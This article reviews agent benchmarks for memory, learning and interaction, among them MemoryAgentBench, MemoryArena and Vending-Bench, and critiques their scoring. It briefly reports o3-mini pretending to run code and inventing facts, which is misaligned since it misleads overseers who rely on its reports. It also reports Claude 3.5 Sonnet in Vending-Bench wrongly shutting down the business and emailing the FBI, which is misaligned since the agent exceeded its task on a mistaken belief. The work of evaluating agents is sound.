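# Testing Language-Model Agents on Memory, Learning and Interaction Instead of Static Questions

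## What static benchmarks measure and what they leave out

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to compare language models. Most well-known benchmarks are static, which means they consist of a fixed set of independent items. The model receives each item whole, answers it and gets one score for it, and nothing carries over to the next item. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MATH, a collection of competition problems, both work this way.

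A model could answer every question in a quiz about a program whether or not it can find faults the manual omits and remember them later. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can handle its stock-keeping software. It could ask fifty questions from the manual, such as which menu holds the export function, or it could give the model a week's work in the program. On Monday, the export function drops every row with an empty date field, a fault that can only be found by comparing the exported file with the original. On Thursday, a manager asks for the quarterly report, which depends on the same export. A model that found the fault on Monday and recorded it gets the report right. One that found it but kept no record has to find it again, and one that never checked sends out wrong figures.

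Work of the second sort calls for an agent, a language model that repeatedly acts and sees the outcome before acting again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of such systems (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is called the backbone, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed in nearly all tests of agents. The harness is the software that supplies the backbone with context, tools and memory and carries out the agent's actions. It has a large effect on results. The survey cites SWE-agent, a coding agent whose developers got substantially better scores from the same model by redesigning the interface between the model and the computer. A score on an agent test therefore measures the model and harness together.

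The context window is the text a model can process at one time, and a week of work can easily exceed it. An agent's persistent state is whatever it keeps outside its weights from one step, session or task to the next, such as notes, logs and saved skills. An episode is one attempt at a task or game, from start to final score. Its length can range from a single step for a quiz question to what might be a hundred for the quarterly report.

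### The update rule

The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, which introduces a benchmark of linked professional assignments, write learning from experience as a single rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the persistent state and e for the experience available at stage n, which includes the agent's actions, their results and any feedback. U is any procedure that uses experience to change θ or s. It can be retraining, which changes θ, or note-taking, which changes s. With frozen weights the rule becomes U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), and all the learning has to happen in s. In the stock-keeping example, s is empty on Monday and e contains the defective export file. U adds a line to s saying that the export drops undated rows, and the agent starts Thursday's report from that updated s.

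A static benchmark puts s back to its initial value, s₀, after every item. For N items x₁ to x_N the overall score is

(1/N) · Σ score(xᵢ; θ, s₀)

If the agent kept its state from item to item, the score would instead be

(1/N) · Σ score(xᵢ; θ, sᵢ₋₁), where sᵢ = U(θ, sᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

U does not appear in the first expression, so two agents with the same backbone and starting state get the same static score, apart from chance, even if one keeps excellent notes between tasks and the other keeps none. Shuffling the items does not change the first expression but may change the second considerably.

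The reset also matches how people ordinarily use these models. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* that language models usually retain nothing from earlier attempts, so they rediscover the same solutions and repeat the same mistakes. To address this, they attached a persistent, evolving memory to a black-box model. The two sums above reflect the benefit of such a memory only if someone runs the items in order and keeps the memory between them. The same fifty questions can be run this way as a task stream, although the memory would help little if the questions were unrelated.

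### Independent items and complete information

Resetting a model between items prevents a benchmark from measuring learning across items, but a single static item can still require learning. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a memorised solution does not help. A model that succeeds has learned something from three or four examples. It then loses what it learned, so the test cannot show whether the model would otherwise have remembered it for the next task or found it useful there.

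Some benchmarks test memory but keep the quiz format. LoCoMo, for example, supplies a long history of interactions and questions about it. The CLE Team object that such a test measures retrieval and reasoning over the history, but not whether the retained knowledge improves later work. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that current memory systems already get close to full marks on recall tests, with no clear sign that this helps agents pursuing a goal. In the stock-keeping case, an agent may correctly answer a question on Thursday about what happened to undated rows on Monday, yet may still run the faulty export when asked for the quarterly report, because that request doesn't mention Monday.

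Tests of action, by contrast, tend to leave out long-term memory. SWE-bench, in which agents repair real faults in open-source code, and WebArena, in which they work on simulated websites, put the agent in an environment that responds. But they usually confine it to one session, and if that session fits in the context window, the agent doesn't need to remember anything beyond it. Letting files persist between tasks is not enough to test learning, because an agent can accumulate notes without getting better at the tasks. The CLE Team therefore ask for a sequence of attempts under controlled feedback. The objection from independence holds whatever agents score, because it concerns how the tests are built.

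A related objection is that a static question contains everything the solver needs, apart from background knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that information rarely arrives like that outside tests, and that an agent has to obtain it by acting on its surroundings. The foundation's own earlier ARC puzzles have this defect, because the solver of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle cannot ask for another example or try out a guess. Its newest benchmark puts the player in a game without instructions.

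A quiz on the stock-keeping software could ask how to check an export for missing rows, and a good answer would show that the model knows the method. Testing whether the model would run the check unprompted during routine work requires an environment where an export has missing rows. A benchmark can also test exploration without testing learning, or learning without exploration. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent has to search an unfamiliar code base for the cause of a bug, but it starts the next bug with an empty memory.

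### Leaked items and full marks

Static tests also become less reliable with age, because public questions find their way into training data and a model may then do well by recognising them. The ARC Prize Foundation found a small example while verifying the scores of Google's Gemini 3. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of integers, and each integer stands for a fixed colour. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither the name ARC-AGI nor this colour code, but Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning.

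The foundation concludes from this that the model's training included enough ARC data for it to recognise the puzzles from the layout of the numbers. The inference is sound, because the number 6 alone gives no hint that it stands for magenta. But the public puzzles use the same colour code as the private ones used for official scores, so knowing the code isn't evidence that private answers leaked. The excerpt also doesn't show how many points this familiarity added to the model's score.

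The foundation's larger worry is that developers can train a model for the test even without leaked answers. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the cycle until millions of examples cover the range of likely puzzles. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained this way needs little adaptation to solve them. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or by design, and recommends private test sets that differ markedly from anything published.

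Answers can also leak when the model can search the web. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that some research agents working on GAIA, a set of questions that require several lookups, found partial or complete answers online instead of doing the research. For comparison, they wrote five new questions in the same style. An agent based on GPT-4.1 got four of the five right but only eight of the fifteen GAIA questions, the opposite of what leakage would lead us to expect. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because there were so few questions and the two sets may not be equally hard.

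Leaks come from using fixed, public questions, which static tests can avoid. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding new problems, which Jain (2025) presents in *Coding Evals* as a way to expose contamination. Interactive tests also leak. OpenAI has publicly abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a filtered set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, the company objected to flawed tests and contamination.

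The other complaint about static benchmarks is that they saturate, meaning that scores rise until they no longer separate one model from the next. Models now exceed 90% on MMLU, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) gives this as the reason for creating Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. A benchmark can also stop serving its purpose before any model reaches 100%. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, was meant to show where ordinary people still beat the best models. Its human baseline is 83.7%, from nine participants. The claim that people outperform every tested model is now crossed out on the project's page.

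Guo and colleagues call static benchmarks nearly saturated and agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, far from solved. That contrast has since weakened. Most frontier models report around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the podcast Latent Space, and SWE-bench's original developers would call it saturated only at 87 to 95%, so little room for improvement remains. As models improve, any test of fixed difficulty eventually stops distinguishing between them. Making the test interactive may delay this, but only until developers train models for it.

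### Equal scores, unequal working

Models can also reach the same score by different means, and the difference may matter later. In *Beyond Completion*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in 20 fairly small open-weight models (0.5 to 35 billion parameters). They defined "completion" as the share of correct answers on a quiz of 100 general questions, and compared it with a test of working memory called WMF-AM. In this test, the model reads a starting number and a series of three, five or seven additions and subtractions, then must give the final total without writing down any steps. For example, if Alice starts with 10 points, gains 5, loses 3 and gains 7, the answer is 19. Most of the models handled single additions well, with accuracy near 96%, but average accuracy fell to about 15% at seven operations.

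Hou and colleagues report that in 30 of 105 pairs of models, the two models' quiz scores were within 0.05 of each other while their probe scores differed by at least 0.10. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so the count evidently leaves out the five smallest of the twenty. The thresholds are lenient given how much probe scores varied between random seeds. For the eight models that the team added to its original seven, the standard deviation averaged about 0.11. Averaging over four seeds reduces that noise, but chance could still explain the gap in some of the 30 pairs.

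Individual rows of the published results are more informative than the count. The last column gives each model's score on ten multi-step agent tasks, and the team tried to predict this score.

| Model | Quiz | WMF-AM probe | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.84 | 0.983 | 0.70 |
| Yi 34B | 0.88 | 0.250 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.350 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.350 | 0.30 |

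The top two rows show the pattern Hou and colleagues have in mind. Yi scores slightly higher than DeepSeek on the quiz, but far lower on the probe and less than half as high on the agent tasks. The bottom two rows do not fit this pattern. Qwen and Mistral are almost level on the quiz and exactly level on the probe, yet one scores three times as high as the other on the tasks, so they differ in some way that neither the quiz nor the probe measures.

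Across all 20 models, probe scores track agent performance. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1, is 0.61 between probe and agent tasks and 0.43 between quiz and agent tasks, though the data are not sufficient to confirm that the first figure is higher. When the models may reason in writing before they answer, nearly all of them score at least 0.93 on the probe and the differences disappear. Agents in use can generally write things down, which largely removes the weakness the probe measures. WMF-AM is also itself a static test, made up of self-contained questions scored separately, so if quiz scores don't show a difference of this kind, a better static test can.

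Agents also differ in how they reach an answer, which the logs of their work can show. Gritta and colleagues wrote checklists of the steps an agent should take and had a language model check the full log against them. One task was to find how many points drivers over 28 scored in a certain Formula 1 race, which the agent first had to identify. GPT-4.1 found the correct answer but added up the points itself instead of using the required code tool, for a weighted compliance score of 84 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini followed the steps more faithfully and scored 97, but got the answer wrong. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini skipped the race calendar, made up the next race and pretended to run code. It scored 25 and also got the answer wrong, so a plain accuracy score would not distinguish it from GPT-4.1-mini.

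Whether mental arithmetic deserves a penalty depends on the job, and whoever writes the checklist decides that in advance. The method shows that a right answer is weak evidence of a sound procedure, but it inspects the procedure afterward and leaves the task unchanged. A benchmark that withholds information or erases the agent's notes changes what the agent has to do to succeed, and can still grade the agent on the result alone.

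### What static tests do well

Static tests still have considerable practical advantages. METR's *Research Update* (2025) notes that automatically scored tests run quickly, can be reused by anyone on a new system, and need no human review of the output. Static quizzes have these advantages most fully, since there is no environment to maintain and each item usually takes one call to the model. Two laboratories can give the same questions under the same conditions and compare their scores directly.

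Automatic scoring measures only what someone has managed to turn into a check. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, had early-2025 agents attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often did what it was supposed to do but could not be added to the project without changes, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. These agents were carrying out tasks rather than answering static questions, so interactive benchmarks with automatic scoring have the same limitation.

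Static tests also make it easier to tell what a score measures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of reliability, uses only questions that call for a single reply, so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the prompts come in families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

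Each model attempts each prompt several times, and the attempts can be scored more or less strictly. The usual measure, pass@1, is the chance of a correct answer on a single try. The lenient measure, pass@4, gives credit if at least one of four tries succeeds. The strict measure, pass⁴, requires all four to succeed, and its family version requires the same for the prompt's variants. The five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries and 100% on the lenient family measure, so they were able to answer every prompt correctly. On the strict family measure they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on the strict family measure than on the lenient one.

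Part of the drop is expected from repetition alone. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are scattered at random, it has a 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, chance of getting four tries in a row right. The drop still matters to someone who has to rely on the model four times running. The choice of questions matters more for interpreting the result. A seed question was included only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the prompts over-represent the easy questions that models find hard. The 85.8% is therefore a poor measure of how often a model fails on easy questions in general. It is still a valid comparison between one try and many on the same material, which Kelly and colleagues made simply by asking the same quiz questions several times.

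Repetition of this kind still starts every attempt from s₀, so a model that miscounts the mugs on its first try cannot learn from that mistake on its second. To measure learning and exploration, a benchmark has to constrain how the agent reaches its result. These process-level constraints can enter the update rule in three places. A constraint on memory applies to what the agent can carry forward. It limits the context window or the persistent state, or spreads the facts that a task needs over several sessions. A constraint on learning over time sets the tasks in sequence, keeps s from one to the next, and compares later performance with earlier performance. A constraint on interaction withholds the rules of the environment, so that e contains only what the agent's own actions have revealed.

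## MemoryAgentBench and MemoryArena: recalling information and acting on it

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, in which an agent reads a long text in pieces and then answers questions about it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a series of linked tasks, such as buying six products that have to fit together, so what it did in one session determines what it should do in the next. The two papers test many of the same memory systems, so readers can check whether the systems that recall well also act well.

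### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Both benchmarks respond to two earlier tests, LoCoMo (2024) and LongMemEval (2025), which ask questions about long conversations. LoCoMo has ten dialogues, each spanning several sessions. *EvalMem* (2026) counts 1,986 questions about them, including 446 that the dialogues do not answer and the system should decline. LongMemEval has 500 questions. In its usual version, LongMemEval-S, each question comes with a history of about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, or roughly 85,000 English words.

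The best systems now get most of these questions right. BiDE-Mem, the memory system in *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (2026), scores 86% or 90% on LoCoMo and 85% or 88% on LongMemEval-S, depending on which of two language models grades the answers. Other recent results are much lower, partly because a different model writes the answers. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets 65.6% on LongMemEval with the best memory system and 66.6% with no memory system, reading the whole history instead.

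LoCoMo scores have little room left to rise, because some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. *DolphinBench* (2026) cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found errors in 99 of the 1,540 answerable questions, or 6.4%. That figure looks about right, since three experts who checked 314 LoCoMo questions for *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 errors, or 6.1%. Under a strict grader, a system that always gave the true answer would score about 94%. But graders are often lenient. Penfield Labs also found that one grader setup accepted about 63% of answers that were on topic but deliberately wrong.

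### How MemoryAgentBench works

Each test in MemoryAgentBench consists of a series of text chunks c₁ to cₙ and a set of questions q₁ to qₘ. The harness sends the first chunk as a message in a simulated chat, with an instruction to memorise it, and the agent updates its memory. Then the second chunk arrives, and so on to the end. Only after the last chunk does the agent see the questions. In the notation of the update rule, the persistent state grows by

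sᵢ = U(θ, sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

and the score is the average over questions that all start from the final state:

(1/m) · Σ score(qⱼ; θ, sₙ)

Each text has between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens and is divided into chunks of 512 or 4,096 tokens. There are 2,071 questions in all. Hu and colleagues ask many questions about each text, which saves money because an agent doesn't have to read up to a million tokens for every question. But it also makes the scores less certain than the number of questions suggests. In several of the tests, all 100 questions concern a single text, so one bad decision about what to store can make an agent answer many of them wrongly.

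The questions cover four abilities:

- Accurate retrieval means finding particular information in the text. In EventQA, the agent reads a novel of more than 390,000 tokens. It then sees up to five events from the story and picks the one that came next from six options.
- Test-time learning means picking up a new task from the text, without any retraining. In one test the agent reads a long list of customers' messages to a bank, each followed by a number that stands for one of 77 kinds of request. It then has to give the right number for a new message.
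- Long-range understanding requires the text as a whole. The agent might have to summarise a novel in 1,000 to 1,200 words.
- Selective forgetting means replacing outdated information. The agent reads a numbered list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and has instructions to trust the higher number. One question asks what language Theodor Herzl spoke. The expected answer is French, because the benchmark has planted that false fact in the text.

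The last of these has a harder, multi-hop version, in which the agent has to combine several facts. To say where someone's spouse died, for example, the agent has to find the current entry for who the spouse is and then the current entry for where the spouse died.

The name "selective forgetting" overstates what the test requires, because an agent can keep both versions of a fact and still get full marks by picking the later one. Forgetting in the ordinary sense, where an agent loses something it still needs, is a separate problem that benchmarks built on task streams measure.

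### What the different systems scored

Hu and colleagues compared three ways of handling the text. A long-context agent keeps the chunks in its context window and drops the oldest when the window is full. A retrieval system stores every chunk outside the model and looks up the ones that seem relevant to a question. The simplest, BM25, matches words. Others compare meanings or, like HippoRAG-v2, build a graph of linked facts. Dedicated memory systems such as Mem0, MemGPT and MIRIX process the text further, for instance by extracting facts or searching their own notes several times before answering.

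| System | Retrieval | Learning | Understanding | Forgetting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, long context | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, long context | 71.8 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 20.5 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, long context | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| BM25 | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 |
| MemGPT | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 28.3 |
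| MIRIX | 47.5 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 8.0 | 26.2 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 21.1 |

The last five systems all run on GPT-4o-mini, so they should be compared with the plain model in the third row. MemGPT, MIRIX and Mem0 do worse than the plain model on every ability, and worse overall than a word-matching search.

Only five of the twelve systems that Hu and colleagues class as retrieval beat the plain model on accurate retrieval, although they write that most do. The plain model, GPT-4o-mini, was also at a disadvantage. Its window holds 128,000 tokens, and the texts in this category average between 197,000 and 534,000, so it had dropped between a third and three quarters of what it had read by the time the questions came. GPT-4.1-mini can hold all of these texts and scores 71.8, compared with 63.0 for MIRIX running on the same model.

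Retrieval systems do worse on understanding because they usually pass ten chunks to the model, which is too few to summarize a novel.

On multi-hop forgetting, GPT-5-mini got 28% and no other system got more than 7%. To check that the questions were answerable, Hu and colleagues gave shorter versions to o4-mini, a reasoning model. It got 80% right with a list of 6,000 tokens, so the questions can be answered, but only 14% with 32,000. All these models are now at least a year old, and current ones may do much better.

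### A fixed text and inherited scoring rules

Every agent in MemoryAgentBench reads the same chunks in the same order, whatever it does. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes much of what makes memory hard in practice. The agent never chooses what to look into, and it never finds out that a bad note led it into a mistake. In the stock-keeping example, it would be reading a log of somebody else's week. Even the test of learning supplies the correct label with each example, so the agent has nothing to discover by trial and error.

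A model with a large enough context window also needs no memory system here. Only the text for the film-recommendation test, at 1.44 million tokens, would not fit in a one-million-token window. On the other tests, a model with that window is doing reading comprehension on a very long document.

Memory systems can still help. On the single-hop forgetting questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 36% when it read everything and 51% when BM25 chose the passages for it, presumably because it had less text to search. Retrieval can also be much cheaper than rereading half a million tokens for every question, but as *DolphinBench* points out, MemoryAgentBench reports running times and not monetary costs. Other benchmarks deal with the problem by limiting how much the agent can keep in context.

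The scoring also has problems, since MemoryAgentBench took many of its rules from the datasets it reuses. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-Mem*, report that the choice of metric has a sizable effect on how systems rank. They mainly criticize substring matching, which gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. A long response is more likely to contain the right words by accident. On the Herzl question, an agent could get credit for writing that one entry gives German and another gives French, without choosing between them.

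Wang and colleagues replaced substring matching with a model grader. That fixes the Herzl case only if the grader is careful, and they instruct it to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". They do tell it to reject some mistakes, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person. But the grader in the Penfield audit accepted wrong answers that were on topic.

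In Wang and colleagues' results, Mem0 averages 37.2, ahead of the better of two plain retrieval systems at 30.7, whereas Hu and colleagues had it about 20 points behind BM25. The two studies also used different answering models and retrieval methods, so the difference in metrics may explain only part of the reversal. Wang and colleagues are also promoting their own memory system, a version of which comes first in their table with 56.7.

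They also object to the false facts in the forgetting test. When the memory contained the planted answer that Herzl spoke French, the answering model, Qwen3.7-Max, could detect that it was false and reply "German" from its own knowledge. The system then lost the point even though its memory had worked. Wang and colleagues therefore advise caution with the single-hop scores and leave out the multi-hop questions, which they argue penalise models with more world knowledge.

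This is a real flaw, but it can't account for most of the low scores. o4-mini got every single-hop question right on the 6,000-token list, including those about planted facts, but fell to 61% at 32,000 tokens. A model that refused to repeat falsehoods would have failed on the short list too. A model may fall back on its own knowledge when it can't find the planted fact, in which case the two explanations overlap. Memory also made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' own single-hop results, where scores ranged from 15% to 66% with the same model answering.

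### How MemoryArena works

MemoryArena has 701 tasks, each a chain of about seven subtasks on average. The agent starts a task with an empty memory. At the beginning of each subtask, the harness retrieves information that seems relevant from memory and adds it to the prompt. The agent then acts, often over many steps, and when it finishes, the memory system selects what to store from the session log. The next session begins without that log. The memory update works as in MemoryAgentBench, except that the log of the agent's own session replaces the chunk cᵢ.

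In shopping, one of the four kinds of task, the agent buys six products in order, choosing each from five options, two of which don't go with earlier purchases. In one example it has already bought a television and a compact soundbar and needs a wall mount. The rules for this step pair a compact soundbar with an articulating mount, not a low-profile one, but don't specify which soundbar the agent bought. An agent that kept its whole history chose correctly. The same model using BM25 retrieved the rules but not the earlier purchase, and bought the low-profile mount.

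The travel tasks start from one person's finished itinerary and add five to eight companions, one at a time, whose requests may refer to the others. For instance, Jasmine wants a breakfast priced within 10% of Rebecca's lunch on the third day, at a restaurant with a better rating. Rebecca's lunch cost $48, so the agent has to find a breakfast that costs between $43.20 and $52.80.

For the formal reasoning tasks, experts with doctorates split the main results of 60 research-level derivations, 40 in mathematics and 20 in physics, into ordered questions. For example, the answer to the second question might be a bound that the agent needs for the fourth. Each task took eight to ten hours to prepare.

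In the search tasks, the agent gets one more condition at each step and has to find a person or thing that meets them all. These tasks show most clearly how an agent's own actions can affect what follows. One began by asking for someone whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones. The agent chose Barack Obama, then checked whether he had named a place. It wrongly decided that he had, because a street in San Jose is named after him. It gave him as its final answer with 95% confidence, although the question was about the co-author of a scientific paper.

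Thousands of people fit that first condition, so the step has no single right answer, even though annotators were supposed to remove steps that the agent could not yet answer. The last step also repeats the full original question, so an agent can succeed without remembering any of the earlier conditions. The scores suggest that this happens, since the agent with BM25 got the final answer right in 28% of the search tasks but averaged only 9% on the steps. The search tasks are therefore a weaker test of memory than the shopping ones, where the missing fact appears only in the agent's own history.

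### Results on MemoryArena

MemoryArena ran most of its tests with GPT-5-mini, which its results table calls GPT-5.1-mini, and changed only the memory. The figures below are the percentage of tasks solved. A shopping or travel task counts as solved only if every step in the chain is right, while the other tasks are scored on the last answer alone.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
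|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history kept | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Text embeddings | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| BM25 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| GraphRAG | 0 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 60 | 17 |
| MemoRAG | 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 40 | 17 |
| MemGPT | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| MIRIX | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 35 | 13 |

The text-embedding system, which looks up passages by similarity of meaning, is slightly ahead on average. The averages are weak evidence, though, because physics has only 20 tasks but makes up a fifth of the average, so a single physics problem changes it by one point.

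Most of the memory systems helped substantially with search but little with other tasks. MemoryArena attributes the gain to length, since a search task produces about 122,000 tokens of history and the other kinds produce 14,000 to 42,000. Even 122,000 tokens fit in the windows of current models, so MemoryArena, like MemoryAgentBench, doesn't require an agent to use a memory system. The dedicated memory systems were also slower, taking 99 to 133 seconds per subtask, compared with 74 for the same model given its whole history.

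The zeros understate how much the agent got right. With its whole history, GPT-5-mini made 58% of the shopping choices correctly. If six purchases were independent and each had that chance of success, it would get all six right about 4% of the time. The actual figure was 1%, which fits He and colleagues' finding that success declines as a chain gets longer. In the travel tasks, the agent satisfied 52% of the individual wishes but completed no group's plan.

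A stronger model helped less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history met 89% of the travel wishes but completed no group's plan. Its average over the five columns was 19% with the whole history and 26% with text embeddings. Today's best models are well ahead of Sonnet 4.6, so they may complete some of the travel plans. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with a weaker model, the small Qwen3-8B. It met between 2.6% and 4.0% of the wishes with every kind of memory, so the results did not distinguish between them.

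Results from different papers are hard to combine. For example, *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) does not use another system's published scores as a baseline, because they came from a different model and protocol.

### Whether recall predicts action

MemoryArena reports that agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo do badly once they have to act on what they remember. That is correct, but MemoryArena's tasks are also harder than LoCoMo's. For example, an agent may fail to derive a bound in learning theory because it forgot an earlier result or because the mathematics is too hard for it.

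One MemoryArena experiment helps to separate failures to recall information from failures to act on it. MemoryArena gave a long-context agent the correct outcomes of all its earlier subtasks, along with short notes on how to reach them, so that it had little left to remember. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, from 6% to 11% in search, and from zero to 5% in travel, while shopping stayed below 3%. Better memory would have helped, most of all in mathematics, but the agent still failed most tasks even when it was given the right information.

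The travel tasks support the same conclusion. When a wish didn't depend on anyone else's plans, an agent with the full history satisfied it 48% of the time. The rate fell to 29% when the wish was one link away from such a plan and to 15% when it was four links away, even though these figures count only cases where the agent had got the earlier links right. The information was always in the context window, but the agent had to find it, work out what it implied and apply it, and it did this less well as the chain grew.

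This gap between having a fact and using it also appears in tests that involve no action. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, describes a study of long-term memory questions in which agents often had the right fact in context and still answered wrongly. The main bottleneck was using evidence rather than retrieving it.

A high recall score does not guarantee success at a task, but it may still help in choosing between memory systems. Seven systems appear in both MemoryAgentBench and MemoryArena. Of the 21 possible pairs, four tie on MemoryArena's average, and in 13 of the other 17, the system with the better score for accurate retrieval also completed more tasks. BM25 and text embeddings do well on both benchmarks, and Mem0 is last or joint last on both. The main exception is MIRIX, which is third of the seven for retrieval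 but joint last on MemoryArena. The comparison is rough, because the retrieval scores come from GPT-4o-mini and the task scores from a stronger model, and several of the differences on MemoryArena are only a point or two.

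## Vending-Bench, LOCA-bench and ChildAgentEval: varying how much an agent can keep in view

An agent with a large context window can do without a memory system in MemoryAgentBench and MemoryArena. A benchmark can prevent this by capping the window or by filling the environment with more text than an agent can comfortably read. Researchers can then vary how much an agent can keep in view while holding the rest of the test constant.

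With a cap of K tokens, the backbone's input at each step consists of its instructions, the last K tokens of the history and anything the agent has looked up in its notes. If Y is the average score, θ the backbone and H the harness, the effect of raising the cap from K₁ to K₂ is

Y(θ, H, K₂) − Y(θ, H, K₁)

The result applies to one backbone in one harness. With a different backbone or harness, a higher cap might help more, or do harm.

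### Vending-Bench: months of business in a 30,000-token window

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine while seeing only the last 30,000 tokens of their history. Both work at Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the vending machine. The run ends if it cannot pay this fee ten days in a row. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by email. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about what they sell. Goods reach a storeroom a few days later. A second agent stands in for the person who would do the physical work, such as filling the machine, collecting the cash and changing the prices. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

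In Vending-Bench, a formula determines how much customers buy. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. The agent doesn't see any of these numbers and has to infer them from what sells.

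To make up for the small window, the agent can keep unlimited notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database that it can search by meaning. A run lasts 2,000 messages unless the agent goes bankrupt first. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which is the sum of its cash in hand, the cash still in the machine and the unsold stock at its wholesale price.

A typical run used about 25 million tokens, but that total includes the same text every time the model rereads it. The history itself is much shorter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, took 51 simulated days on average to fill its 30,000-token context.

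Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, and o3-mini averaged $907. The other seven models finished below the human baseline of $844, which came from one person who played for five hours. That person got through only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs averaged more than 120, so Sonnet had far more time to sell.

Sonnet's five runs varied widely. Three made a profit, but the worst ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, Sonnet saw that the expected delivery date had arrived and assumed the goods had too, but they were due later that day. When the second agent could not find them to stock the machine, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. It then mistook the continuing $2 fee for fraud and wrote an email to the FBI. The same mistake about deliveries set off failures in several other models.

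### Whether a full window caused the failures

Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents with larger windows did worse, and they used their notes about as much as agents with smaller ones. The researchers take this as a sign that models handle information less well when they have more of it in context. The evidence is weak because each setting had five runs, and at 30,000 tokens only two of the five made any profit. One more lucky run at 60,000 tokens could have changed the order.

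Vending-Bench also checked whether agents stopped selling around the time their context windows filled up. The table gives the average day of each event.

| Model | Window full | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
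| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.17, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns did not come from the context window filling up. But the correlation rises to 0.81 if a single row, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is removed. That model's average and worst results are identical, so it probably completed only one run, while the others completed five.

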